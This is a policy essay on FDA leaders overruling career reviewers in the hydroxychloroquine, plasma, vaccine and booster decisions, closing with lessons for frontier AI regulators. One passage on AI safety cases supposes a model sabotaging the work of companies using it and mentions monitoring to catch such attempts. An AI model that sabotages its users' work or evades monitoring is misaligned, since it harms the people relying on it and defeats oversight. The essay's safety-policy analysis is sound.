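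These rules give leaders more discretion than they have in an ordinary review. Evidence too weak to support approval may support either granting or refusing an authorization under the "may be effective" standard. Reviewers may have days rather than months to find and document problems. A senior official also signs the authorization, so leaders don't need to take the decision away from a division that disagrees.

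### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine are old malaria drugs, and doctors also prescribe hydroxychloroquine for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On 28 March 2020, the day after Azar's declaration, the FDA authorized the use of both drugs from the national stockpile for hospitalized COVID-19 patients who could not join a clinical trial.

The memorandum that FDA later published shows that the agency had little evidence. Chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine had both acted against the virus in laboratory cells. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement with chloroquine but did not specify what the comparison group had received. In a French study, 20 patients who took hydroxychloroquine had less virus after six days than a comparison group, but the researchers had not assigned treatment at random.

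The FDA still had a case for acting. COVID-19 was filling hospitals and had no approved treatment. Doctors knew the drugs' risks from decades of use, and hospital staff could watch patients for heart problems. Many doctors were already prescribing the drugs for COVID-19, which made them harder for other patients and researchers to get.

President Trump had been promoting hydroxychloroquine for more than a week before the authorization. On 19 March he said it could be a "game changer", with Commissioner Stephen Hahn standing beside him, and two days later he demanded its immediate use. Mehmet Oz, a television doctor, sent enthusiastic emails about the drug to Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator. On the day of the authorization, she forwarded one to Hahn within an hour of receiving it.

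The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published these messages in August 2022. Democrats led the panel, as PBS's *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment* (2022) noted, but much of its report rests on emails, texts and Hahn's own testimony. The March messages show strong White House interest in the drug, but no order to authorize it. The FDA also limited the drug's use to hospital patients, a much narrower authorization than Trump seemed to want.

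On 13 April Amy Abernethy, the FDA's second-ranking official, texted Hahn about a study suggesting that chloroquine was unsafe. The subcommittee's chairman later told Hahn in a letter that a senior official had warned him about the questionable science and the health risks (Clyburn, 2021). On 24 April the FDA publicly warned that the drugs could cause heart rhythm problems and that people should not take them for COVID-19 outside hospitals or trials.

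The agency's pharmacologists then found a flaw in the original reasoning. Supporters had compared the concentration that stopped the virus in a laboratory dish with the large amount of drug that accumulates in the lungs. The pharmacologists thought they should have compared it with the concentration of drug circulating freely outside cells, which was far too low at the authorized doses. A dose high enough to work would have been toxic. The pharmacologists' analysis, submitted on 15 May, relied partly on papers the FDA had already used in March.

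New trials also suggested that hydroxychloroquine did not help. In a randomized trial of 150 hospital patients, those who took the drug did not clear the virus any sooner than those who did not. A much larger trial found no benefit for survival, length of hospital stay or the need for a ventilator. On 15 June, 79 days after the FDA issued the authorization, its chief scientist, Denise Hinton, revoked it. The federal agency that had requested the authorization had asked for the revocation that day.

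Doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine after the FDA revoked the authorization, because the drug was approved for other diseases. The authorization was not the main reason people were taking it, since prescriptions rose by nearly 2,000 percent in March 2020 and almost all of that increase came before the FDA issued the authorization. Trump's promotion of the drug is a more likely cause.

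### The campaign to bring it back

The evidence of pressure is much stronger for the period after the revocation. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser with no medical training, repeatedly urged Hahn to authorize the drug again. Hahn told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that this pressure was inappropriate.

Steven Hatfill, a volunteer adviser Navarro had brought into the White House, drafted a new request at Navarro's direction. He chose the Henry Ford Health System in Detroit to submit it and told a cardiologist there never to mention the White House together with his name. This made the request look as if it came from independent doctors. Henry Ford submitted it on 6 July, and the FDA rejected it in August.

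As the campaign continued, Senator Ron Johnson reported that the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, had said he would ask Azar to "issue whatever approval HHS can issue". Azar might have had the legal power to do so, since the statute assigns emergency authorizations to the secretary. But no new authorization followed. The FDA's leaders, who had accepted the drug too quickly in March, refused to accept it again after seeing the trial results.

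### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma, which comes from people who have recovered from an infection, contains antibodies that might help patients who have not yet made their own. By August 2020, tens of thousands of Americans had received it for COVID-19 through a program led by the Mayo Clinic. Everyone in the program received plasma, so it had no untreated group for comparison.

The FDA was preparing to authorize plasma in the second week of August. NIH officials, including the director, Francis Collins, objected that there was too little evidence that it worked, and the agency decided to gather more. The consultation required by statute thus gave scientists outside the FDA a chance to slow the decision, but not to block it.

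Trump was unhappy about the delay. Hahn testified that Collins had told him of the President's "dismay" at possible NIH roadblocks. According to press reports, Trump also complained to Collins that doctors were hurting him in the polls and demanded an authorization by Friday, 21 August, three days before the Republican National Convention began.

That Friday, Hahn's chief of staff texted the FDA's chief counsel that she would like to be able to tell Meadows the authorization was done. On Saturday Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying treatments until after the election, and Hahn called him that afternoon. The FDA issued the authorization on Sunday.

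The scientific work was also nearly finished. Marks told Hahn on Friday that he expected an analysis of new plasma samples by Sunday, and he reported the result on Saturday evening. Among patients under 80 who were not on a ventilator and had received plasma within three days of diagnosis, survival after a week was 35 percent better with high-antibody than with low-antibody plasma. The timing is therefore consistent with political pressure, but also with the agency acting when its analysis was ready.

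The result was evidence that the antibodies helped, and doctors had used plasma widely without finding a major safety problem. Under a standard of "may be effective", that was a respectable case. But the comparison could not show that plasma was better than no plasma, and patients who received different units might have differed in other ways. A randomized trial could have answered the question. Authorization risked making trials harder to run, however, because patients could get plasma without risking a placebo.

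### The misstated survival benefit

At a White House press conference that Sunday, Hahn said that if the data held up, plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with COVID-19. He had confused a relative difference with an absolute one. If 10 of every 100 patients given low-antibody plasma died, a 35 percent reduction in deaths would save 3 or 4 people per 100 rather than 35.

Trump and Azar made similar claims at the same event, and an FDA Twitter account repeated the mistake. Earlier that day, Hahn had told his staff that he liked the phrase "35% increase in survival", and Emily Miller, a political appointee who handled the agency's press relations, had advised him to keep the message positive. Hahn apologized the next day without clearing his statement with the administration. He also moved Miller to another job.

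The health department then ordered the FDA to cancel the contract of the consultant who had advised Hahn to apologize. The subcommittee called this possible retaliation, but the timing does not prove the motive. *Trump HHS advisor pressured FDA, says House subcommittee* (Mezher, 2021) reports emails showing that an administration official had pushed to authorize both plasma and hydroxychloroquine.

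Hinton signed the plasma authorization, as she had for hydroxychloroquine. Later randomized trials found that plasma generally did not save lives among hospital patients. In February 2021 the FDA limited its use to high-antibody plasma for hospital patients who were early in their illness or had weak immunity. That December it narrowed the authorization again to patients with weakened immune systems, and the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* now lists it as revoked. These revisions, made as evidence arrived, could not undo what viewers had heard from the commissioner.

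### Two months of vaccine safety data

The plasma episode made the next decision harder. The FDA would soon have to judge the first COVID-19 vaccines, which the government planned to offer to millions of healthy people. In a September poll cited by Sidley, most respondents worried that the agency would give in to White House pressure and approve a vaccine without making sure it was safe and effective.

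During the summer the FDA had decided that, to provide enough safety data, companies should follow participants in their large trials for a median of at least two months after the last dose, so that at least half were followed that long. Hahn said the agency chose this period based on published research and its own experience of when side effects appear. It told manufacturers this informally while they were designing their trials, then sent formal guidance to the health department and the White House for clearance in September.

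Because the leading vaccines required two doses several weeks apart, the rule's two further months of follow-up made it unlikely that the FDA would authorize one before the presidential election on 3 November. Hahn testified that Meadows and other officials objected to the 60-day follow-up and wanted changes. Azar and two of his senior aides, none of them a doctor or vaccine specialist, also questioned the timeline and its scientific basis. On 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move" that the White House might not approve.

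Hahn refused to change the guidance. He argued that its content had to remain scientific, and that the public would trust the vaccines less once the press reported any change. Marks pointed out to him that the World Health Organization's proposed criteria were stricter than the FDA's. On 29 September, with the guidance still held up, Marks wrote that the uncertainty was causing more problems than a decision either way would.

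The agency then published the standard another way. Its vaccine advisory committee was due to meet later in October, and the FDA normally releases briefing materials before such meetings. On 6 October the agency posted the materials with an appendix that summarized its advice to companies, including the two months of follow-up. Hahn told the White House that the materials were coming but did not ask for permission. Later that day Meadows called to say the formal guidance was approved.

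### Was the delay worth it?

The White House could reasonably argue that time mattered. COVID-19 was killing hundreds of Americans a day, and if a vaccine worked, even a short delay would mean more deaths. Some side effects could also appear after two months, so choosing two months of follow-up involved a judgment about how much risk to accept, and elected leaders have some claim to make that judgment.

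But the rule probably caused little delay. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied for authorization on 20 November, once it had the follow-up data. If the company could otherwise have applied immediately, the rule delayed it by about 11 days. In return, the FDA could tell a worried public that it had kept to a standard it had set before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

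The White House kept pressing the FDA after Pfizer applied for authorization. On 10 December, after the advisory committee had voted in favor, Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to authorize the vaccine. The next day Trump told Hahn on Twitter to get the vaccines out, and Meadows called Hahn. Hahn testified that Meadows made an unfinished remark that might have concerned Hahn's job. The press reported that Meadows had told him to resign if the FDA did not act that day.

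The FDA issued the authorization that evening. A threat to Hahn's job would have been improper, but it came after the scientific decision and could have changed little more than the hour of signing. The agency authorized Moderna's vaccine a week later, on 18 December (Federal Register notice, 2025).

### The booster plan of August 2021

The next year, under a new administration, leaders and scientists disagreed about booster doses, less over safety data than over the goal of vaccination. By the summer of 2021, protection against infection was waning and the more contagious Delta variant was spreading, but vaccinated people were still well protected against severe illness. Leaders who wanted to prevent infections had good reason to offer another dose, while scientists who cared mainly about hospital admissions and deaths saw much less need for one.

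On 18 August the Biden administration announced a plan to offer all adults a booster at least eight months after their second dose, beginning the week of 20 September. Janet Woodcock, who had overruled the eteplirsen reviewers five years earlier and was now acting FDA commissioner, signed the announcement with the heads of the CDC and NIH. The announcement made the plan conditional on an independent FDA evaluation, but reviewers had to assess boosters knowing that their commissioner had endorsed a starting date.

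On 31 August the FDA announced that Marion Gruber, who ran its vaccine office, and her deputy, Philip Krause, would leave that autumn. Unnamed colleagues told reporters that both were frustrated about the booster plan and the CDC's role in vaccine decisions. The FDA did not give this as the reason in its announcement.

In *The Lancet* on 13 September, Gruber, Krause and other scientists argued that the evidence did not yet show that the general population needed boosters. They wrote that studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people could mislead because the groups differed in other ways. They also argued that extra doses might cause side effects such as myocarditis, and would save more lives if given to unvaccinated people.

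### The advisory committee's two votes

Pfizer had asked for full approval of a booster for everyone aged 16 and older. Its own study measured antibodies in only about 300 people who received a third dose. The strongest evidence of protection came from Israel, where researchers studied 1.1 million people aged 60 and over. People who had received a booster had about one-eleventh the rate of confirmed infection of people without one, and far less severe illness. FDA staff noted in their briefing document that the existing vaccines still protected Americans against severe disease and death.

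The advisory committee met on 17 September and voted 16 to 2 against approving the booster for everyone aged 16 and older. Members then voted 18 to 0 that, under the emergency standard, the known and potential benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 65 and older and those at high risk of severe illness. In an informal poll, they also supported including health workers and others with high exposure at work.

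The two votes were consistent. Older people stood to benefit more, and the Israeli data came from people of that age, while young men had a higher risk of myocarditis and less to gain. But the change from approval to emergency authorization also lowered the standard of evidence, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift in votes came from the narrower group and how much from the lower standard.

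On 22 September, the FDA authorized boosters for these groups and, in line with the informal poll, for people aged 18 to 64 with frequent exposure at work or in institutions. The chief scientist still had the power to sign the authorization. The scientific process had considerably narrowed the administration's original plan, which covered all adults. The CDC's advisers then voted against including people on the basis of their jobs, but the agency's director, Rochelle Walensky, included them anyway.

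In October the FDA's advisers unanimously supported a Moderna booster for similar groups and a second dose for all adults who had received Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine. On 19 November the agency authorized Pfizer and Moderna boosters for all adults. It did not hold another committee meeting, saying the requests raised no questions that would benefit from further discussion.

### Were the leaders right about boosters?

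By November the leaders had a better case than in August. Pfizer had reported a randomized trial of about 10,000 people in which those who received a booster had around 95 percent fewer symptomatic infections than those who received a placebo. Cases were rising again before winter, and several states had already begun offering boosters to all adults. A single rule for all adults was also easier to follow than a list of eligible jobs and illnesses.

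A week after the expansion, the World Health Organization named the Omicron variant, which evaded much of the protection from two doses. Boosters restored some of that protection. This made the decision look farsighted, but the FDA could not have based it on a variant that scientists had not yet identified.

The objections still had merit. Pfizer's trial showed that a booster prevented infections for at least a few months, but it could not show how many healthy young adults would avoid hospital. For young men, the likely benefit was small and the risk of myocarditis was higher than for most people. The committee had refused to support boosters for their age group two months earlier. New data may have justified a different answer, but that was a good reason to ask the committee again, and it could have met within weeks. The same argument about healthy people came up again in 2025, when Prasad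 restricted COVID-19 vaccines.

### Shown and alleged pressure

| Decision | What documents, testimony or public statements show | What remains alleged or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, March 2020 | Trump demanded its use; the White House forwarded supporters' emails to Hahn | That anyone ordered the FDA to authorize it |
| Hydroxychloroquine, after June 2020 | Navarro pressed Hahn; Hatfill wrote the new request | That Meadows asked Azar to bypass the FDA |
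| Convalescent plasma | Trump attacked the FDA publicly; Hahn's staff tracked Meadows's interest in the timing | That Trump set a deadline because of the convention |
| Vaccine guidance | White House and health department officials objected and held it up for weeks | That Meadows told Hahn by phone that the White House would not clear it |
| Boosters | The administration announced a starting date before the FDA's review | That the plan caused Gruber and Krause to leave |

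The pressure over the vaccine guidance was among the best documented, but it changed the outcome least. The FDA had told companies what data it wanted before any of them had results, and they were already collecting it. Changing the standard in September would have meant explaining to the public why two months of follow-up was no longer necessary. The guidance was not legally binding, so it held mainly because it would have been hard to abandon publicly.

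Plasma had no such protection, because the FDA had not published how much the treatment had to improve survival, or compared with what. So nobody could point to a rule the agency had broken when it authorized plasma on the eve of the convention.

With hydroxychloroquine, the main protection was that the FDA could reverse itself quickly. Researchers were still running trials, and the agency had authorized the drug only for patients who could not join one. When the results arrived, Hinton could revoke the authorization without a hearing.

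Revoking an authorization helps much less with a vaccine, because it can't undo doses already given. It is therefore more important to set the standard beforehand, as the FDA did for the first COVID-19 vaccines. For boosters, the agency had not published a comparable standard for how far protection had to fall, or against what kind of illness, before healthy adults needed another dose. The administration instead announced a date for boosters, and the scientists had to argue about the standard as that date approached.

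## The case for and against letting leaders overrule scientists

The booster dispute was mainly about whether vaccination should aim to prevent infections or only severe illness. No trial can settle which aim should come first, and this is the best reason for giving leaders the final decision.

### Values, caution and divided experts

Most hard approvals involve a similar choice. A statistician can estimate how likely it is that chance produced a drug's apparent benefit, but can't use statistics to decide how much doubt patients with a fatal disease should accept. Voters cannot remove a reviewer whose answer they dislike, but they can vote out a President, who can dismiss a health secretary or a commissioner.

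Reviewers may also be too cautious. One who approves a harmful drug may have to answer to Congress, but hardly anyone questions one who demands another trial. *Former FDA Officials* (Vinluan, 2026) reports that Harpreet Singh, who left as an FDA cancer division director in 2024, said in June 2026 that much of what she had asked of companies was "close to infeasible or very challenging". She was conceding that she had asked too much, but not that she had refused good drugs, since she did not think she would change any of her decisions.

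Experts also disagree with one another, and somebody has to settle their disputes. The clinical reviewer wanted to approve aducanumab and the statistician did not, so any decision would have gone against one of them. *The Future of Drug Safety* (National Academies, 2007) noted press accounts of tension between the staff who review drugs before approval and those who monitor their safety afterwards. A director who oversees many products can also notice when two divisions treat similar evidence differently.

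But most of the arguments for letting leaders overrule reviewers would also support giving that power to a career scientist. Only the argument from elections requires a politician or a political appointee, and Scott Gottlieb, an FDA commissioner in the first Trump administration, would limit their role to setting policy. In *Making the FDA Great Again*, he writes that elected officials and their appointees should influence which diseases get more attention, how flexible the standard is for a new technology, and how much uncertainty society accepts in return for earlier access. Career experts, he says, should then apply those policies to individual products. He argues that politicians who ignore this division lose influence, because people resist a decision more when it looks political than when it looks regulatory.

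Gottlieb's distinction is sensible, although he sits on Pfizer's board and drug companies like predictable reviews. But it is harder to apply than it sounds. Prasad's limits on COVID-19 vaccines followed a general policy, and Gottlieb would let leaders set such policies. But Prasad and Makary announced this one without first asking for public comment, and applied it to vaccines that the staff had already finished reviewing.

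Accountability also depends on the public knowing who made the decision. People knew the decision was Sebelius's because she signed the order. Voters can't judge an official for privately telling reviewers to wait if they don't know it happened.

### Whether career staff may hold final power

Some lawyers think the Constitution requires leaders to keep control. *But Who Rules the Rulemakers?* (Erickson and Berry, 2019), a study for the Pacific Legal Foundation, bases this argument on the Appointments Clause, which governs how officials with significant federal power get their jobs. The President nominates the most senior officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the President, a court or a department head appoint lesser ones. Career employees have usually gone through neither process, so on this view they cannot issue binding rules. The study compares letting them issue rules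 to a Supreme Court justice letting law clerks publish opinions in their own names.

The foundation examined all 2,952 rules that the health department issued from 2001 to 2017 and found that career employees had issued 98 percent of the FDA's rules. It was suing the FDA over one of those rules at the time, and "unconstitutional" is its own legal judgment. The 98 percent figure is based on who signed each rule and doesn't show whether the commissioner agreed with it.

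The study did not cover product approvals, but a court could extend the reasoning to them, since allowing a drug to be sold is also an exercise of federal power. That would be a strong objection to giving reviewers irreversible authority, but a much weaker one to the present system, because senior officials can take back any decision they have delegated. The power to override is therefore part of why it is defensible to let career staff sign approvals.

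The Supreme Court has since strengthened the President's position. On 29 June 2026 it ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected them. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains the majority's reasoning that all executive power belongs to the President, so those who use it must answer to the President. The Court did not decide whether the same applies to lower-ranking officers, and the ruling may also affect job protection for civil servants.

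### Distance from the evidence, and pressure

One argument against overrides is that leaders usually know less about the drug. Reviewers spend months with the trial data, while a commissioner or secretary has many other duties and usually reads summaries. Leaders also hear more from people with a stake in the result. Woodcock acknowledged in 2026 that she had faced political pressure over decisions during her career, and said leaders had traditionally shielded their staff from it, according to Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA Officials Express Concerns Around Remaining Expertise, Political Influence at Agency*. But the power to override also attracts pressure, because people have little reason to lobby someone who cannot change the outcome.

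Legal scholars usually worry about industry capturing an agency from outside. *Executive Capture of Agency Decisionmaking* (Whelan, 2022) treats interference by the executive branch as capture from within. Both kinds of influence can be present in the same decision. Moderna, for example, got its flu vaccine application reviewed after the commissioner had discussed it with the President.

A leader can also choose the result first and look for reasons later. Galson had all but decided the Plan B case, and Woodcock the eteplirsen case, before staff finished their reviews. Even if such a leader is right, reviewers may stop pointing out problems, leaving the leader with less information for later decisions.

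Scientists who are overruled may also leave. Nicole Gormley, who ran the FDA's division for blood cancers, resigned in May 2026. She said she had felt free to follow the science until the current administration. Gottlieb writes that the agency's cancer center has lost about half of its roughly 100 clinical reviewers since January 2025, though some of those departures were due to layoffs and general turmoil rather than overrides.

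The evidence on public trust is less direct. GAO's *Experts Identified Safeguards to Help Selected HHS Agencies* (2023) cites a September 2020 poll by the health research group KFF, in which about four in ten adults said that both the FDA and the CDC gave "too much attention" to politics in their work on COVID-19. KFF asked about politics in general, during a pandemic and an election campaign. The result shows that many people suspected interference, but not how they react when a leader openly overrules reviewers and explains why.

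### What FDA scientists have reported

The survey with the best response rate dates from 2002, when the health department's inspector general polled 846 scientists in the FDA's drug center. About 47 percent responded, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications*. Of the 360 who answered a question about pressure, 63 (18 percent) said they had been pressured to approve a drug or recommend its approval despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality, Fox News' *Survey* reported. Only 17 percent thought the FDA had adequate procedures for handling scientific disagreements, according to MDedge.

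Public Citizen pointed out that the inspector general's report did not identify who applied the pressure. It could have come from a political appointee, a company or an immediate supervisor who read the data differently.

In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists and another advocacy group surveyed FDA scientists and received 997 replies. They reported that 18 percent had been asked, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or change information or conclusions. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Scientists Report Their Safety Concerns in Poll* gave 15 percent for the same question because it included people who had answered "not applicable" in the total. The survey also found that 61 percent knew of cases in which political appointees had "inappropriately injected themselves" into FDA decisions, though many of those answers could refer to a single notorious case, the Plan B dispute, which was then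 in its third year. Nearly three quarters of respondents said that the FDA's actions always or frequently matched its scientific findings.

Later surveys were more favorable but less reliable. In 2011 the Union of Concerned Scientists sent its questions to 7,043 FDA scientists and again received 997 responses, about 14 percent. *Voices of Scientists at the FDA* (2012) reported progress since 2006. In 2018 only 354 of 9,378 scientists replied, or 3.8 percent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019). Pink Sheet's *US FDA Scientists Give Leadership High Marks; Some Worry About Industry Influence* reported that 65 percent of those who replied felt their direct supervisors backed them on politically contentious positions. With so few replies, the result could be wrong in either direction, because scientists with a grievance may be more likely to answer and frightened ones may keep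 quiet.

Fear seems to keep some staff quiet. In a GAO review of the pandemic years, staff at three health agencies gave fear of retaliation as one reason for not reporting possible interference, according to Government Executive (2022). A few at the FDA and CDC thought officials had altered or suppressed findings. GAO interviewed only 16 employees across the three agencies, so this shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

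None of these surveys covers the disputes of 2025 and 2026, and their questions were about pressure and altered documents, not overrides. A director can sign a contrary decision without altering the staff's reviews, and doing so may put less pressure on reviewers than persuading them to change their recommendation.

### Why the famous cases are a poor test

A simpler test would be to ask who turned out to be right.

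| Case | Leader compared with reviewers | Level | Written reasons | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B, 2004 | Stricter | Acting center director | Yes | FDA allowed sale to adults in 2006 |
| Plan B One-Step, 2011 | Stricter | Health secretary | Yes | Judge found the reasons inadequate in 2013 |
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | More lenient | Center director | Yes | Clinical benefit still disputed |
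| Aducanumab, 2021 | More lenient than the statistician, stricter than the clinical reviewer | Office director, with the center director's support | Yes | Biogen ended the confirmatory trial early; two similar drugs worked |
| Elevidys, 2023–2024 | More lenient | Center director | Yes | Larger trial missed its main goal; FDA narrowed the label after two deaths |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2025 | Stricter | Center director | Yes | Unsettled |
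| Tzield, 2026 | Stricter, by delay | Acting center director | No | Her successor cleared the way for approval two months later |

The leaders do badly in this table, but its cases are a biased sample. People know about these cases because somebody sued, resigned, appealed or investigated. An override that worked out well, or that the reviewers quietly accepted, rarely leads to an inquiry. The 1998 approval of thalidomide over reviewers' objections, for example, appears in GAO's report on Plan B because the FDA needed a precedent to defend itself.

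A fair test would include every override over several years, as well as the cases where leaders had doubts but deferred to the reviewers. Some of those deferrals were probably mistakes too. Outsiders cannot run this test because the FDA publishes full reviews mainly for the products it approves.

A bad result also doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Suppose a leader approves three drugs for a fatal disease, each with mild side effects and a one-in-three chance of working. On average, two will fail and critics will call the leader reckless, but refusing all three would have denied patients the one that worked. Later events can also make a decision look wise, as Omicron did for the broad booster decision. It is fairer to judge leaders by what they knew at the time and whether they dealt honestly with the reviewers' objections.

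Wrongful refusals are also harder to detect than wrongful approvals. Once a drug is on sale, doctors report side effects and the company may have to run further trials, although a drug that is useless but harmless can escape notice for years. If the FDA refuses a drug, the company may abandon it, and then nobody learns whether it worked or which patients it would have helped. The public record therefore probably makes overrides that approve a drug look worse than overrides that refuse one.

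### Moving the FDA out of the health department

In 2016, six former commissioners proposed making the FDA an independent agency (Mukherjee, *Six Former FDA Chiefs Say It Should Be an Independent Agency*). In 2019, seven former commissioners, appointed by presidents of both parties, announced a fuller proposal (Aspen Institute, *Former Commissioners Call for the FDA to Be Made into an Independent*). They included Hamburg, whom Sebelius had overruled, and Califf, who had refused to overrule Woodcock. The seven expected independence to make decisions more predictable, speed up the response to emergencies and sustain public confidence. Stephen Hahn, who ran the agency in 2020, has also said there is a strong case for restructuring it (Perrone, *Former FDA chief on the case for a more independent agency*).

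Dan Troy, David Beier and a co-author, all former federal officials, agreed that the health department and the White House meddled too much in the FDA. But in *FDA reform* (Health Affairs Blog, 2019) they judged that the risks of separating the FDA from the department were "likely to outweigh any benefits". They objected, among other things, that an independent FDA would not have to follow Justice Department policies, as Issues & Insights (2019) noted. The health department told GAO that separation would disrupt the FDA's work with other health agencies (GAO, *Structural Characteristics That Can Help Insulate HHS Agencies against Potential Political Interference*, 2022).

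Making the FDA independent would probably have changed the Plan B One-Step decision, because no secretary could have ordered Hamburg to refuse the application. President Obama could still have dismissed her, but he would have had to do it himself and in public. Independence would not have helped the eteplirsen reviewers, because the official who overruled them worked inside the FDA.

*Slaughter* makes independence less valuable than it was when the commissioners proposed it. Congress could still move the FDA out of the department, but it probably could not stop the President from dismissing the agency's leaders at will. The Congressional Research Service suggests other tools for agencies run by a commission, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. Such rules could have a serious drawback at a drug regulator,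 because a vacant seat or a party dispute could hold up a drug that no scientist objected to.

In *Evaluating the Case Against FDA Independence*, Zettler and Sachs (2026) accept that there are good reasons to want a more independent FDA. But they see advantages in the present structure, and think there may be ways to protect career experts' decisions without redesigning the whole agency.

### Fixed terms

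A former commissioner suggested to GAO that commissioners serve six-year terms, so that the job would not follow the election cycle. Institute directors at the National Institutes of Health already have five-year terms. But if the President can dismiss a commissioner at any time, a fixed term mostly limits how long the commissioner can stay. A fixed term also has no effect when acting officials fill the post, and some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

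Protected terms might do more for center directors, if the courts allowed them. If Marks had had one, he might still have led CBER in April 2025, when its staff were ready to approve Novavax's vaccine. Brenner could still have told the staff to wait, but a director who agreed with the reviewers could have objected. The same protection would have covered Marks when he overruled his own staff on Elevidys, so a protected term helps reviewers only if the director listens to them.

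### A legal barrier around product reviews

Woodcock and Pazdur both say that the current administration has breached the "firewall" between politics and drug reviews. That firewall was mostly a custom. Woodcock recalled that the FDA used to have few political appointees, who worked on policy rather than approvals. GAO counted five appointees in 2016, ten in 2020 and three in 2022, so their number can change quickly.

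Congress could turn the custom into law by letting appointees set policy and priorities but forbidding them to direct decisions on particular products. The 11 experts GAO consulted in 2023 similarly thought a political official could properly ask an agency to speed up a project, but not distort the science behind a decision.

Woodcock doubts that barriers work. "You can build all the firewalls you want," she said, but they will fail if an administration is determined and nobody controls it. Promises are even weaker. As acting commissioner, Diamantas pledged to minimize political interference and listen to career scientists (Turow 2026, *FDA Leadership Upheaval*), but he was gone within seven months. A statute would last longer, but one that kept every presidential appointee away from product decisions would invite a legal challenge based on *Slaughter*. A narrower law that might survive could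 let the commissioner decide any application in a signed, public decision, but forbid private instructions to the staff.

Such a law might have stopped the order to delay Novavax's vaccine in April 2025, if it covered the official who gave it. It would not have applied to the eteplirsen decision, because Woodcock was a career official. Congress would also have to decide how to treat center directors chosen for their views. If the law left them out, an administration could get around it by appointing a director who shared its views.

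### Mandatory written reasons

GAO's experts also wanted agencies to disclose when a political official stops, delays or alters a normal process, and to document how they reached the decision. They recognized that paperwork slows decisions and that staff may be less frank if they expect the public to read an unpopular opinion. A rule could avoid much of this loss of frankness by requiring reasons only from the person who overrules the reviewers. Such a rule would also be less vulnerable to legal challenge than job protection, since the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

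The FDA has begun publishing its letters declining to approve products. George Tidmarsh, then the head of CDER, argued that this made advisory committee meetings on individual drugs "redundant", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Former FDA officials disagreed. The FDA sends such a letter after it has made its decision, and the letter need not reveal that the reviewers wanted to approve the drug.

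For Tzield, an enforceable rule would have required Høeg to put her objections in the file in April 2026. The reviewers could then have compared them with the drug safety office's findings and would have had a written decision to appeal. But the voucher council's rules apparently already required her to give reasons, and nothing happened when she didn't. Congress or the FDA could attach a consequence to failing to give reasons. For example, if a leader has filed none by the decision date, the official who would normally sign the decision could go ahead and sign it.

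Leaders can still give poor reasons in writing. Woodcock, Marks and Prasad all explained their overrides at length, and none changed their decision when others objected. But a court can test written reasons, as Judge Korman did with Sebelius's.

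## What the FDA record implies for frontier AI regulators

An AI regulator's staff would need something to review before anyone could overrule them. This would most likely be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long written them. An AI developer would start with a claim, such as that its model will not sabotage the work of the companies using it, and break it into smaller claims that a reviewer can check. The developer might argue that the model isn't skilled enough to do serious damage, that monitoring would catch an attempt, or that the model has shown no tendency to try.

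As in drug law, the company has to make the case that its model is safe. A reviewer can reject the case because one step in the argument is weak, without proving that the model is dangerous, and a leader can overrule the reviewer by judging that step strong enough. The FDA has had many disputes of this kind, but nobody has tried its rules at an AI regulator, so any lesson for AI is an inference from decisions about drugs and vaccines.

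### Who can stop a release

As of December 2026, no developer in the United States, Britain or the European Union legally needs government approval before releasing a frontier model. But a few officials can restrict a model or force it off the market.

The EU has the clearest power. Its AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts the work to its AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and tell its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the Office doesn't have to act. The arrangement is much like the FDA's, in that political leaders hold the legal power,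 technical staff do the work and outside experts advise.

The US Commerce Department contains both the main testers of AI models and the official who has blocked one. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with developers. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency or cover every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

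On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. That part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license.

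Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June the government let a small group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions by letter. A cabinet secretary's department was able to force two models off the market and restore them within three weeks without a licensing law.

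The administration treated OpenAI more gently over GPT-5.6. At the administration's request, the company first limited the model to customers the government had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI scheduled the wide release for 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (*Scoop*, 2026), but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

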